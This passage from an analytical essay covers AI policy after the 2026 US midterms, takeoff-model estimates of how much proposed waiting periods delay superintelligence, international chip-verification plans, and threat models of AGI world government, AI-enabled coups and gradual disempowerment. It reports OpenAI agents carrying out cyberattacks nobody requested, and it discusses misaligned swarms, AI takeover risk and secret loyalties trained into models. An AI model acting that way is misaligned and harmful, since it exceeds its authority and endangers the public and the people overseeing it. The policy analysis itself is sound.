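Public concern was therefore strong enough to make the president hold a signing ceremony, but not to make him accept a limit on development. His refusal is fairly good evidence that it matters who is president. The heads of several leading companies had asked for a slowdown and a majority of the public thought one would be good, so a president more sympathetic to the idea would have had an unusually easy opportunity to act on it.

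Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes Trump's position mainly to competition with China. Trump's own explanation, however, fits badly with the determinist argument that this rivalry leaves any president little choice. He told reporters he had not wanted to cooperate much with China "because we're leading", and a country with a comfortable lead has more room to slow down than one about to fall behind.

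The closest Beijing came to a reply was an agreement with Washington, made during Xi Jinping's visit there in late September, to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. This may stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't slow anyone's research. Earlier in 2026, at the World AI Conference, Xi had called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and to keep AI under human control. Herd considers this a sign that a negotiated slowdown is plausible. It might be, but the speech committed China to nothing, and Trump's refusal meant that Xi never had to say what he would give up.

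### Bills in Congress

Congress has not filled the gap. The United States still had no federal law regulating frontier models at the end of October 2026, and the bills before Congress pull in different directions:

- The data-centre bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would ban upgrades to existing sites as well as new construction. The safeguards it demands include laws to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI and to make companies submit models for review before release.
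- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed in September 2025 that developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them.
- Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, proposed in the same month that AI companies be able to apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules.

All three bills will expire on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress takes office, unless the outgoing one passes them first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, and they would then face a Democratic majority. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats have far fewer seats than that, so a strict law would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

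The election's more certain effect is to make it harder for Congress to pass a national law overriding state AI rules, Leading the Future's main aim, because such a law now needs Democratic support. Even when Republicans controlled both chambers, in July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. SB 53 is therefore probably safer than it was, and its author, Wiener, has won a House seat from which he can defend it.

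Some Republicans think their party should act on AI before the next election. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Sean Spicer (2026), once Trump's press secretary, urges Congress to write Trump's accord into law so that the party can win the issue by 2028. His appeal is at least a sign that people close to the president see a political risk in doing nothing. A law based on the accord would make audits compulsory but would leave companies free to train whatever they liked.

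### The 2028 primaries

If a president can refuse a slowdown that companies ask for and block one that Congress passes, the choice of the next president could matter a great deal. Herd argues that the primaries, when each party picks its candidate, will be decisive. He expects every candidate in the general election to promise caution about AI because voters want to hear it, whereas in the primaries voters can still choose someone who means it. Both parties will have open contests in 2028, and Herd thinks the next president could easily slow development, even without Congress.

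The main objection is that too few primary voters care about AI. One of Herd's commenters cites a poll in which a third of voters named the economy as the top issue and 7% named immigration, while AI did not appear. On AI, 22% agreed more with Democrats and 23% with Republicans, and 51% saw no difference between the parties or did not care, compared with only about 20% on immigration, crime, the environment and abortion. The commenter expects that AI will not decide either party's primary.

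Herd replies that, on the same numbers, people's top concerns are so scattered that AI would rival immigration if only a few percent named it as theirs. He argues that this would be enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire. He adds that politicians with no firm view tend to come to believe what they keep repeating, especially when their advisers are sincerely worried. This seems plausible for a candidate who has never thought about AI, but less so for one whose donors want the opposite.

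The first primaries are more than a year away, and opinion can shift in less time than that, as it did on data centres in early 2026. As recently as September 2025, 44% of Americans supported building them and 42% opposed it, according to a Heatmap poll cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

The available candidates are a more serious problem for Herd's plan. Another commenter lists betting odds for the next president: 22% for Vice President J. D. Vance, 13% each for Ocasio-Cortez and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, 11% for Senator Jon Ossoff and 9% for Newsom. The candidates' beliefs about AI don't predict their policies well. Vance takes powerful AI seriously and has read *AI 2027*, but tends to dismiss safety concerns. Ocasio-Cortez calls AI a bubble, yet her data-centre bill would slow it more than any other proposal from a leading candidate.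 Someone who wants AI to slow down might therefore do better with a candidate who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy than with one who believes in it.

The timing of elections may matter most. The next US president takes office on 20 January 2029, about 26 months after METR's November 2026 results. If AI time horizons kept doubling at the rate METR found, they would grow about 150-fold by then, from 27 hours to roughly 4,000, or two years of full-time human work. The trend may not last that long. If it does, AI will probably matter far more to voters in 2028 than it does now, but the winner may take office after AI companies have automated much of their research.

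## Models and expert estimates of what a slowdown would change

If AI companies might automate their own research before the next president takes office, it matters how long a slowdown would delay this. Several forecasters tried to calculate the delay in late 2026, after people inside the companies had proposed ways to slow down.

### The pacing proposals

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research could make AI advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. They did not promise to slow down themselves, and said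 that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A determinist could cite this as testimony that competition constrains even the people who run the laboratories, although the signatories evidently think governments could reduce that pressure.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

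Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he believed "even an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

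Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, outlines legislation. Its most specific measure for slowing development is a waiting period. After training a model significantly more capable than existing ones, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh reports that the company also postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

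A waiting period needs a clear starting point. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests starting the period when a company sends an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights). Until the period ended, the company could test the model's safety and continue training it, but not use it for other work. Banning further training would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

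### How the takeoff model works

The calculations mostly rely on a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads and that published *AI 2027*. It treats AI research as a loop:

1. Human researchers and AI systems write the code for experiments and run them on the company's chips.
2. Their research taste, meaning their judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, determines how much each experiment teaches.
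3. The lessons lead to better algorithms, which together with growing compute produce a more capable model.
4. The new model writes more of the code and has better taste, so the next round goes faster.

The model's main outside input is compute. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), which adapts the model, reports that the original assumes compute grows by about 180% a year whatever happens to AI. The model therefore leaves out any extra investment that rapid progress might attract and any cuts that might follow a stock market crash. In the model, AI's research taste rises by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If taste follows a bell curve among human researchers, an AI that started at the median would have better taste than all but about one researcher in 740 after one such year.

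The model estimates when AI will reach certain milestones. One is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company has when it would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI researchers, even if it could replace its staff with the best humans in the world. Another is top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks and so exceeds what AGI requires. Superintelligence comes after that.

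Nobody knows how strong each link in the loop is, so the forecasters run the model many times with different values. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) kept only the runs that matched METR's assessment of Anthropic (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent doubling in the speed of progress. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds progress up about 1.7-fold (roughly 2^0.8).

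In the runs that fit, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. After also considering simpler extrapolations, Lifland and colleagues expect one sometime in 2027, and give a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

### What the proposed delays change

A waiting period changes the last step of the loop, because research then depends on the best AI model that has completed its wait rather than the newest one. The table shows how long this delays each milestone in the model. The medians for the first two milestones come from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), and the figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

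| Waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-expert-dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | at least 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | about 2 months | up to 5 months | not estimated |

Lifland gives a single range for waits of 60 to 90 days, which the table splits between its last two rows.

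Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are so short because research continues with a model only slightly behind the newest one. A simple equation shows how this works. Let x be the capability of the newest model, w the waiting period, and g a constant. If progress is proportional to the capability of the model doing the research, then

x′(t) = g · x(t − w).

Without a wait, x grows exponentially at the rate g. With a wait, it settles into slower exponential growth at a rate λ, where

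λ = g · e^(−λw).

Suppose capability doubles every 180 days without a wait, and superintelligence requires an eightfold increase, which takes 540 days. A 14-day wait then adds about 28 days, and a 60-day wait adds about 114. These inputs are invented, but the results are fairly close to Gould and Bostock's. With a 60-day wait, the model doing the research has about 83% of the newest one's capability, so research slows by 17% instead of stopping. The total delay exceeds a single waiting period because the wait also delays each model's use in building the next.

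Anthropic's six-week training delay has even less effect. The model's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The company's researchers keep working during those six weeks and its supply of chips keeps growing, so the delayed training run can start with better methods and make up most of the lost progress. The delay may still be useful for improving security.

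Both waiting-period calculations also rest on assumptions that favor the policy. Lifland assumes the 60-to-90-day rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements. If one company waits while an equally advanced competitor doesn't, the competitor may build the first superintelligence.

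### Four months and "an extra year or two"

A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, and Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's present proposals would not gain the year or two he hoped for from pacing. By the simple equation, gaining a full year would take a waiting period of about 225 days. The AI Futures Project has suggested letting only models at least nine months old assist with AI research, which by the same equation would gain about fourteen months. So a waiting period could in principle do what Amodei wants, but it would have to be several times longer than the one he proposes.

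In the earlier illustration where alignment takes ten years of research on average, researchers would have about a 10% chance of solving it in time if superintelligence were one year away. An extra 126 days would raise this to 13%, an extra year and a half to 22%, and an extra ten years to 67%.

That illustration treats every month of research as equally valuable, which is doubtful. Amodei thinks today's models offer far more insight than those of 2023, and by the same logic, research time during takeoff should be more valuable than time before it. That favours waiting periods over an early pause, because waiting periods delay progress mainly during takeoff, when each new model is a large advance. But researchers would still have to learn what they need within a few months. Kokotajlo considers this absurd for a problem as deep as building a mind that is smarter than its makers and shares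 their values, because some failures may stay hidden until it is too late to correct them.

The mathematician Olle Häggström dismisses Anthropic's commitment more bluntly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier likened Amodei's position to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but after seeing the 14-day figure he decided that 85 km/h would have been more accurate. He supposes that superintelligence might be six generations of Claude away. Even if all research stopped for 14 days in each generation, that would add only 84 days.

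A law could require longer waits, but it would bind only companies under American control. Lifland argues that making the risk really low would require many years of slowdown, which is far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably also require an international agreement. Most estimates of the lead range from three to ten months. Unless China slowed down too, a 60-day waiting period would use up much of that lead, and a two-year delay would exceed it. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so China might slow anyway. The success of distillation partly supports his view, but it also suggests that China could keep closing the gap while the American companies waited.

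Amodei is reluctant to go further partly because of China and partly because he believes the right choices can make the risks very small without a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei has to believe this, because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if competent engineering and moderate caution are enough. If alignment is much harder than that, Anthropic hastens the danger by advancing AI, even as its good practices improve the industry's standards.

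### Technical assumptions that move the date further

The estimates of four weeks or four months are less reliable than their precision suggests, because the model that produced them had just missed badly. Less than three months before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. They then conditioned the same model on METR's figure, which makes it match that one observation but doesn't correct whatever made the observation so unexpected.

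ronbodkin's variant shows how much can depend on one assumption. It divides research taste in two. One part is skill at finding improvements that still work when a company runs them at full scale, which AI can practise because the results are measurable. The other is a sense of whether a measured improvement is really useful, which is much harder to practise. If both parts improve at three standard deviations a year, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves at only half a standard deviation a year, it arrives in February 2029.

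That is a difference of 20 months, at least four times the delay from a 60-to-90-day waiting period. Either assumption could be right. METR's finding that models did poorly at designing evaluations for its staff supports the slower one, and the recent acceleration at Anthropic supports the faster one. As long as experts disagree this much about the technology, the policies companies have proposed for themselves explain little of the uncertainty about the date.

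Some people outside the AI Futures Project also expect very fast progress. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, unless somebody slows development. He wants the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their weights and research secrets from being stolen. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through the takeoff, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

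### A ten-year delay by agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, describes a slowdown that delays superintelligence by ten years. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence and instead let AI advance slowly under joint supervision. Companies publish their research so that dozens of competitors around the world can catch up. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses at AI that matches the best human experts and uses it to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write in their announcement of the scenario that it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

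*AI 2040* calls this scenario Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains that it assumes a wise American government while other countries pursue their own interests. The ten-year delay is therefore a different kind of number from the 126 days. Gould and Bostock specified a policy and calculated a date, whereas *AI 2040* starts with a date and works out which policies might achieve it.

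They had two reasons not to choose a much longer delay. First, the two countries might fall out. Russia suspended the New START nuclear arms treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026, while the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after about three years. Second, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI cheaper to train, until a few scattered supercomputers were enough and inspectors could no longer find them all.

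The economy would still change quickly during the "slowdown". In the scenario, it grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. This pace makes Plan A easier to sell to people who want growth, but two rival governments would have to stay committed to the same agreement through a very turbulent period.

### How the two countries would check on each other

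Plan A assumes that each government will cheat if it can, so it relies on tracking chips. Inspectors at the few factories that make advanced chips would check that new ones went only to licensed data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres. The owners would move these chips to sites that both countries could inspect.

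*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to check a chip's location. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could start at once if governments let them in. The other way is for hardware on the chip to report its location, which requires fewer visits but more technical preparation.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder, particularly when neither country trusts the other's hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the traffic between machines. Separate computers with no network connection would then examine the records, and could repeat some of the calculations to confirm that the operator had declared them honestly. This would not require a chip that both governments trusted. Astral Codex Ten reports that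 suitable monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, so a government that waited for takeoff before ordering it might get it too late.

The cost is small by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the increase in the price of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1 to 1%.

The remaining 1.5% of chips could supply a secret project. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is another reason to finish the alignment work within about that time. The agreement would also have a built-in deterrent, because if it collapsed, both countries would have far more compute than when they signed it and a renewed race would go even faster. Kokotajlo therefore wants any data centres built under the agreement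 to be destroyed if it breaks down.

### How likely Plan A is

*AI 2040* puts the probability of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He prefers it because he thinks every alternative is worse. Overall, he doesn't expect anyone to solve the problem in time.

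The paper's probability of an agreement implies that politics could account for most of the uncertainty about when superintelligence arrives, even though the agreement is unlikely. If the agreement has a 10% chance of happening, would delay superintelligence by exactly ten years, and is the only political influence on the date, the delay has a mean of one year and a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) × 10, or 3 years. If the technical date is independent of politics and has a standard deviation of 2 years, politics accounts for 9/(9 + 4), or 69%, of the variance. The share is 54% with a 5% chance of agreement and 80% with a 20% chance.

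An unlikely agreement can therefore account for most of the uncertainty about the date, because it would change the date so much. But if the technical date had a standard deviation of 5 years instead of 2, politics would account for only 16 to 39% of the uncertainty.

### Objections to Plan A

Algorithms are harder to inspect than chips because a better algorithm may exist only in a researcher's head. Several readers raised this problem in comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. One doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold through regulation, and imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics suspect that the dataset has made the company's model smarter, but the American regulator has 200 employees and many other complaints to investigate. By the time it gets an answer, companies in several countries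 have copied the method and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it.

Plan A tries to slow such progress, and its requirement that research be published reduces the commercial reward for finding new methods. But Romeo Dean, who co-wrote it, has conceded that regulation would have to do most of the slowing. Publication also spreads each discovery. Another reader wanted secrecy instead, with security clearances for researchers and penalties for sharing advances. But Washington and Beijing would both still learn about any breakthrough, and each could use it without the other knowing.

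The reader who imagined the Indian company would rather destroy the factories that make advanced chips and the lithography machines they depend on. Rebuilding them might take 10 to 20 years, so a broken agreement would be much less dangerous. Defenders of Plan A answered that this might well be as good as their own plan, but that 100,000 hidden chips would give a cheating country a greater advantage if few others had any. The same reader guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30 to 50% as large as dismantling the chip industry would. If Leicht is right that no government will knowingly cause a crash, this is a serious obstacle to either policy.

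A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise the scenario thought it gave too little attention to domestic politics. Republicans fear that AI companies will censor them, Democrats fear the power of technology billionaires, and China's leaders care a great deal about stability. Both governments might therefore become cautious for their own reasons, well before superintelligence, and a treaty based on existing national laws would be harder to abandon. On this view, treating a race as the default may help cause one. Kokotajlo has since moved some way towards this position, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

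The consultant also doubted that takeoff would be so sudden, since AI's effects on the world have lagged far behind its test scores. If that continues, governments will have much longer to respond and the case for an emergency treaty will be weaker. Kokotajlo replied that using AI to speed up AI research is a real-world effect, probably the most important one. METR's later assessment of Anthropic supports his point about research but provides little evidence about how quickly a company with advanced AI could gain power outside its own data centres.

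### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and a co-author of *AI 2040*, tried to estimate how much political will changes the danger. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of effort. Each gives developers a different amount of lead time, which is time they can spend on safety without losing the race.

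| Plan | Who makes the effort | Lead time | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | 10 years | Large investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | The company spends its lead on alignment, then hands further work to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | The team gets what safety research it can from limited compute |
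| E | Almost nobody | None | Work on creating political will is the main option left |

His estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. If they are even roughly right, politics greatly affects how safely AGI arrives, whether or not it changes the date.

Judged roughly by lead time, the four months from Amodei's proposed 60-day waiting period would fall within Plan C's range, and the year or two he hopes for would fall within Plan B's. This comparison overstates the waiting period's benefit, because Plan C assumes that the company devotes its lead to alignment, whereas Amodei's rule would let it keep using slightly older AI to make its models more capable.

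Greenblatt's estimates are conditional. They give the risk in worlds where each level of effort occurs, and don't directly show how far the risk would fall if somebody created more political will in this one. An invented example shows how different the two can be. Suppose alignment is easy in half of possible worlds, with a takeover risk of 5%, and hard in the other half, with a risk of 80%, and that political will affects neither risk. Suppose also that when alignment is easy, AI tends to misbehave openly while it is still weak, which alarms politicians and gives researchers something to study. Strong political will therefore appears in 90% of the easy worlds and only 10% of the hard ones. The risk is then 12.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80%) in worlds with strong will and 72.5% in the rest.

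This gap is nearly as large as Greenblatt's, even though political will has no effect in the example. The bias could also run the other way. If governments act mainly when alignment looks very hard, the worlds that follow Plan A are unusually dangerous, and the conditional estimates understate how much political will helps.

The five plans also differ in several ways at once. Moving from Plan E to Plan A adds ten years, a great deal of money for safety research, and governments that take the danger seriously. There is no reason to expect that a treaty would lower the risk to 7% if it delayed superintelligence by a decade while nobody funded alignment. None of the plans corresponds to a company that spends heavily on safety without gaining any time.

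The people who make these estimates are few and tend to share assumptions. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Greenblatt and Alexander worked on its scenario. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. Their estimates still differ somewhat. Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe under Plan A at 15%, about twice Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of takeover, although catastrophe is a broader category.

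Some of these forecasters have very good records. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that Greenblatt ranked second among 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI developments in 2025, and that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for 2026 closely resembled what happened. Their records are a good reason to take their forecasts of AI capabilities seriously, but a weaker reason to trust their estimates of takeover risk, because takeover has never happened and at most one of the five plans will be tried. If Plan D ended without a takeover, nobody could tell whether Greenblatt had overestimated the danger or humanity had been lucky.

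Someone can believe that political will would make AI far safer and still prefer to prepare for its absence. Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) similarly warns against giving up good preparations for a world without a global pause for a tiny increase in the chance of one. He wants safety-minded companies to be ready to pause together for as long as their joint lead allows, and to spend that time on alignment research using their most advanced AI.

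## Who would hold power after AGI

Greenblatt's plans are meant to stop AI from taking over. If one works, a person, company or government will control the AI instead. Who that is matters, unless the differences between builders are as trivial as the stakes argument requires. Since nobody has built AGI, most of the evidence on this question is reasoning from premises. The main exception is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on how the military may use Claude.

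### From AGI project to world government

In *AGI and World Government*, a short note from January 2026 that its author calls work in progress, Forethought argues that the first organisation to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The argument needs four premises:

1. The project manages to align its AGI, so the AGI follows principles that somebody chose.
2. The project's governing board chooses those principles, and has the last word when they are unclear or need changing.
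3. An intelligence explosion turns AGI into superintelligence, and gives the project enough of a lead to dominate everyone else.
4. Nobody takes over the project or forces it to share its AI before then.

The board's decision-making rules would then, in effect, apply to the whole world. Forethought suggests that such a project might quickly automate 99% of the economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The board could still choose to give power back.

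If alignment fails, the AI does not follow the board's principles and the argument no longer holds. The board might also lose control to its chief executive, who could outwit or ignore it. Forethought considers this a major risk for a private company, because nobody designed corporate governance to restrain political power.

The intelligence explosion is the most uncertain premise. Chinese companies are only months behind American ones, but this doesn't refute the premise. A lead of fixed length becomes more valuable as progress speeds up, so even a few months could become enough for world domination. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lead means time horizons about 3.2 times as long. If progress became ten times as fast and the follower stayed six months behind, the ratio would be 2^(60/3.6), or roughly 100,000. However, time horizons are a poor measure of military power,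 and faster progress might also shorten the lag.

Whether anyone could stop an AGI project depends on who runs it. A company's own government can stop it, as the June 2026 shutdown showed, but no higher authority can stop a government project. Other countries would have to threaten war or withhold something the project needs, such as the lithography machines that only ASML makes. Withholding those machines works only while the project still needs new chips.

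If this scenario is taken seriously, Forethought recommends that several democracies run the project together, so that one government could resist if another became authoritarian. It prefers this to a body representing every country, partly because it doubts the United States would accept such a body and partly because of a survey covering 24 countries. In the survey, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Forethought also recommends fixing each country's share of the votes in advance, because otherwise a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

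A drawback of this advice is that a coalition that includes the whole chip supply chain would make a world government more likely, though less dangerous. Such a coalition may be the kind of project most likely to end up ruling the world, because so few outsiders could resist it, while a company is the least likely.

### Coups with AI

An AGI project could also change who rules its own country. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start. Plotters with AI soldiers and officials would not have depended on those officers.

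Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys no one else. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, and that loyalty would spread as the government and the army adopted the model. Or a few people could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The obvious precautions are to train military AI to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and ensure that no single office controls the best systems.

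All these precautions have to be in place before the AI is powerful enough to matter, so they depend on today's governments and companies. The danger probably also depends on robots, because software alone can't replace most of the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty in the US military. A fast takeoff could therefore produce superintelligence well before any government had an army that could not refuse orders, although a superintelligence might find other ways to gain control. The plotters would also be at risk, because they would be giving weapons to AI with few humans left to restrain it if it turned out to be misaligned.

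### How long early choices could last

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a coup could matter in the long run, even though governments and constitutions rarely last more than a few centuries. Under the definition of lock-in he takes from Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, a feature of society is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was reasonably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are plausible afterwards. A locked-in feature may keep changing. For example, an American-led world and a Chinese-led one might both change a great deal over the centuries without ever becoming alike.

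MacAskill explains how AGI could preserve a constitution indefinitely. The rulers would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, then give it control of the police and the army. They would store copies in several places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working AGIs learned and changed, the original AGI would check that they still had the same goals, as if the Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he had meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the other's AI.

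Such a system would preserve mistakes just as reliably. If the first AGI slightly misunderstood the constitution, every later check would confirm the misunderstanding.

Other technologies could remove other causes of change. Rulers who never aged would not need successors. Parents and companies could choose the values of the people and AIs they created, so a dictator might face no opposition even without surveillance. Once people had invented nearly everything possible, new inventions would no longer upset the balance of power. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first might keep them for good.

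Rulers wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risks shrink. If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, and the chance keeps falling towards zero. If its risk of losing power starts at 10% and halves each period, it has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

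Forethought also suggests that an AGI coalition begin with temporary rules and renegotiate them after some years. The precedent is Intelsat, a satellite consortium whose members signed an interim agreement in 1964 and a permanent one in 1971. But a coalition with superintelligence, unlike Intelsat, might be able to conquer a member that wanted new terms. It might therefore use its temporary powers to avoid the renegotiation, unless its founders had trained the AI to enforce the deadline.

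If MacAskill is right, politics before AGI could have effects that last as long as civilisation. His example is the American Founding Fathers. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, a constitution written in 1787 will have shaped the very distant future. For this to happen, the founders' values had to survive for more than two centuries, their country has to win, and the people in charge at that point have to choose those values over their own. That choice depends mostly on politics close to the transition.

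MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future could be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That figure is his judgement, and it leaves about two-thirds of the variance for later generations. The mechanisms he describes preserve accidents as well as deliberate choices, so the period before AGI could be decisive even if nobody controlled it.

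### If states no longer need their citizens

MacAskill's argument is about people who use AGI to keep power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that ordinary people could lose their power even if nobody plans to take it, AI improves slowly and no AI schemes against them.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why governments serve their citizens at all. Voting is the obvious reason, but states also need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. This need gave even autocrats a reason to educate their subjects, and it limits how badly a ruler can treat the population that supplies his soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this less visible dependence may matter more than elections, and that people underestimate it because no state has ever been without it.

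AGI could end governments' dependence on their citizens' work. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of American federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year, and most of that came from people's work. If AI did the work, the revenue would have to come from the owners of AI or from the AI systems themselves. A government would then lose little by neglecting schools, and it could use AI to predict and prevent protests. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

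Competition drives this process, much as it does in Dafoe's account of technology. Companies and countries that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't, and the richest companies can then lobby against rules that might slow them down. People might remain wealthy for a time while losing influence. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities.

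The best existing evidence comes from what political scientists call rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. These states tend to be less answerable to their citizens, although researchers disagree about how much of the difference is due to oil. The Gulf monarchies grew rich before they had strong elected institutions, and they are still monarchies. Norway had been a democracy for generations when it found North Sea oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests the institutions a country has before a windfall influence how the windfall affects it. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and defend the country, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people for any of these things.

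Retired people are another partial counterexample. They do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet Social Security and Medicare take about a third of the American federal budget, largely because retired people vote. Younger workers also help protect these benefits, since they have an interest in receiving them when they retire. If AGI made everyone economically unnecessary, nobody with economic leverage would share that interest.

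This is one of the two scenarios that Jedlička faults for leaving out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would unite to stop the process, but they argue that people may not manage to coordinate because the pressures in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

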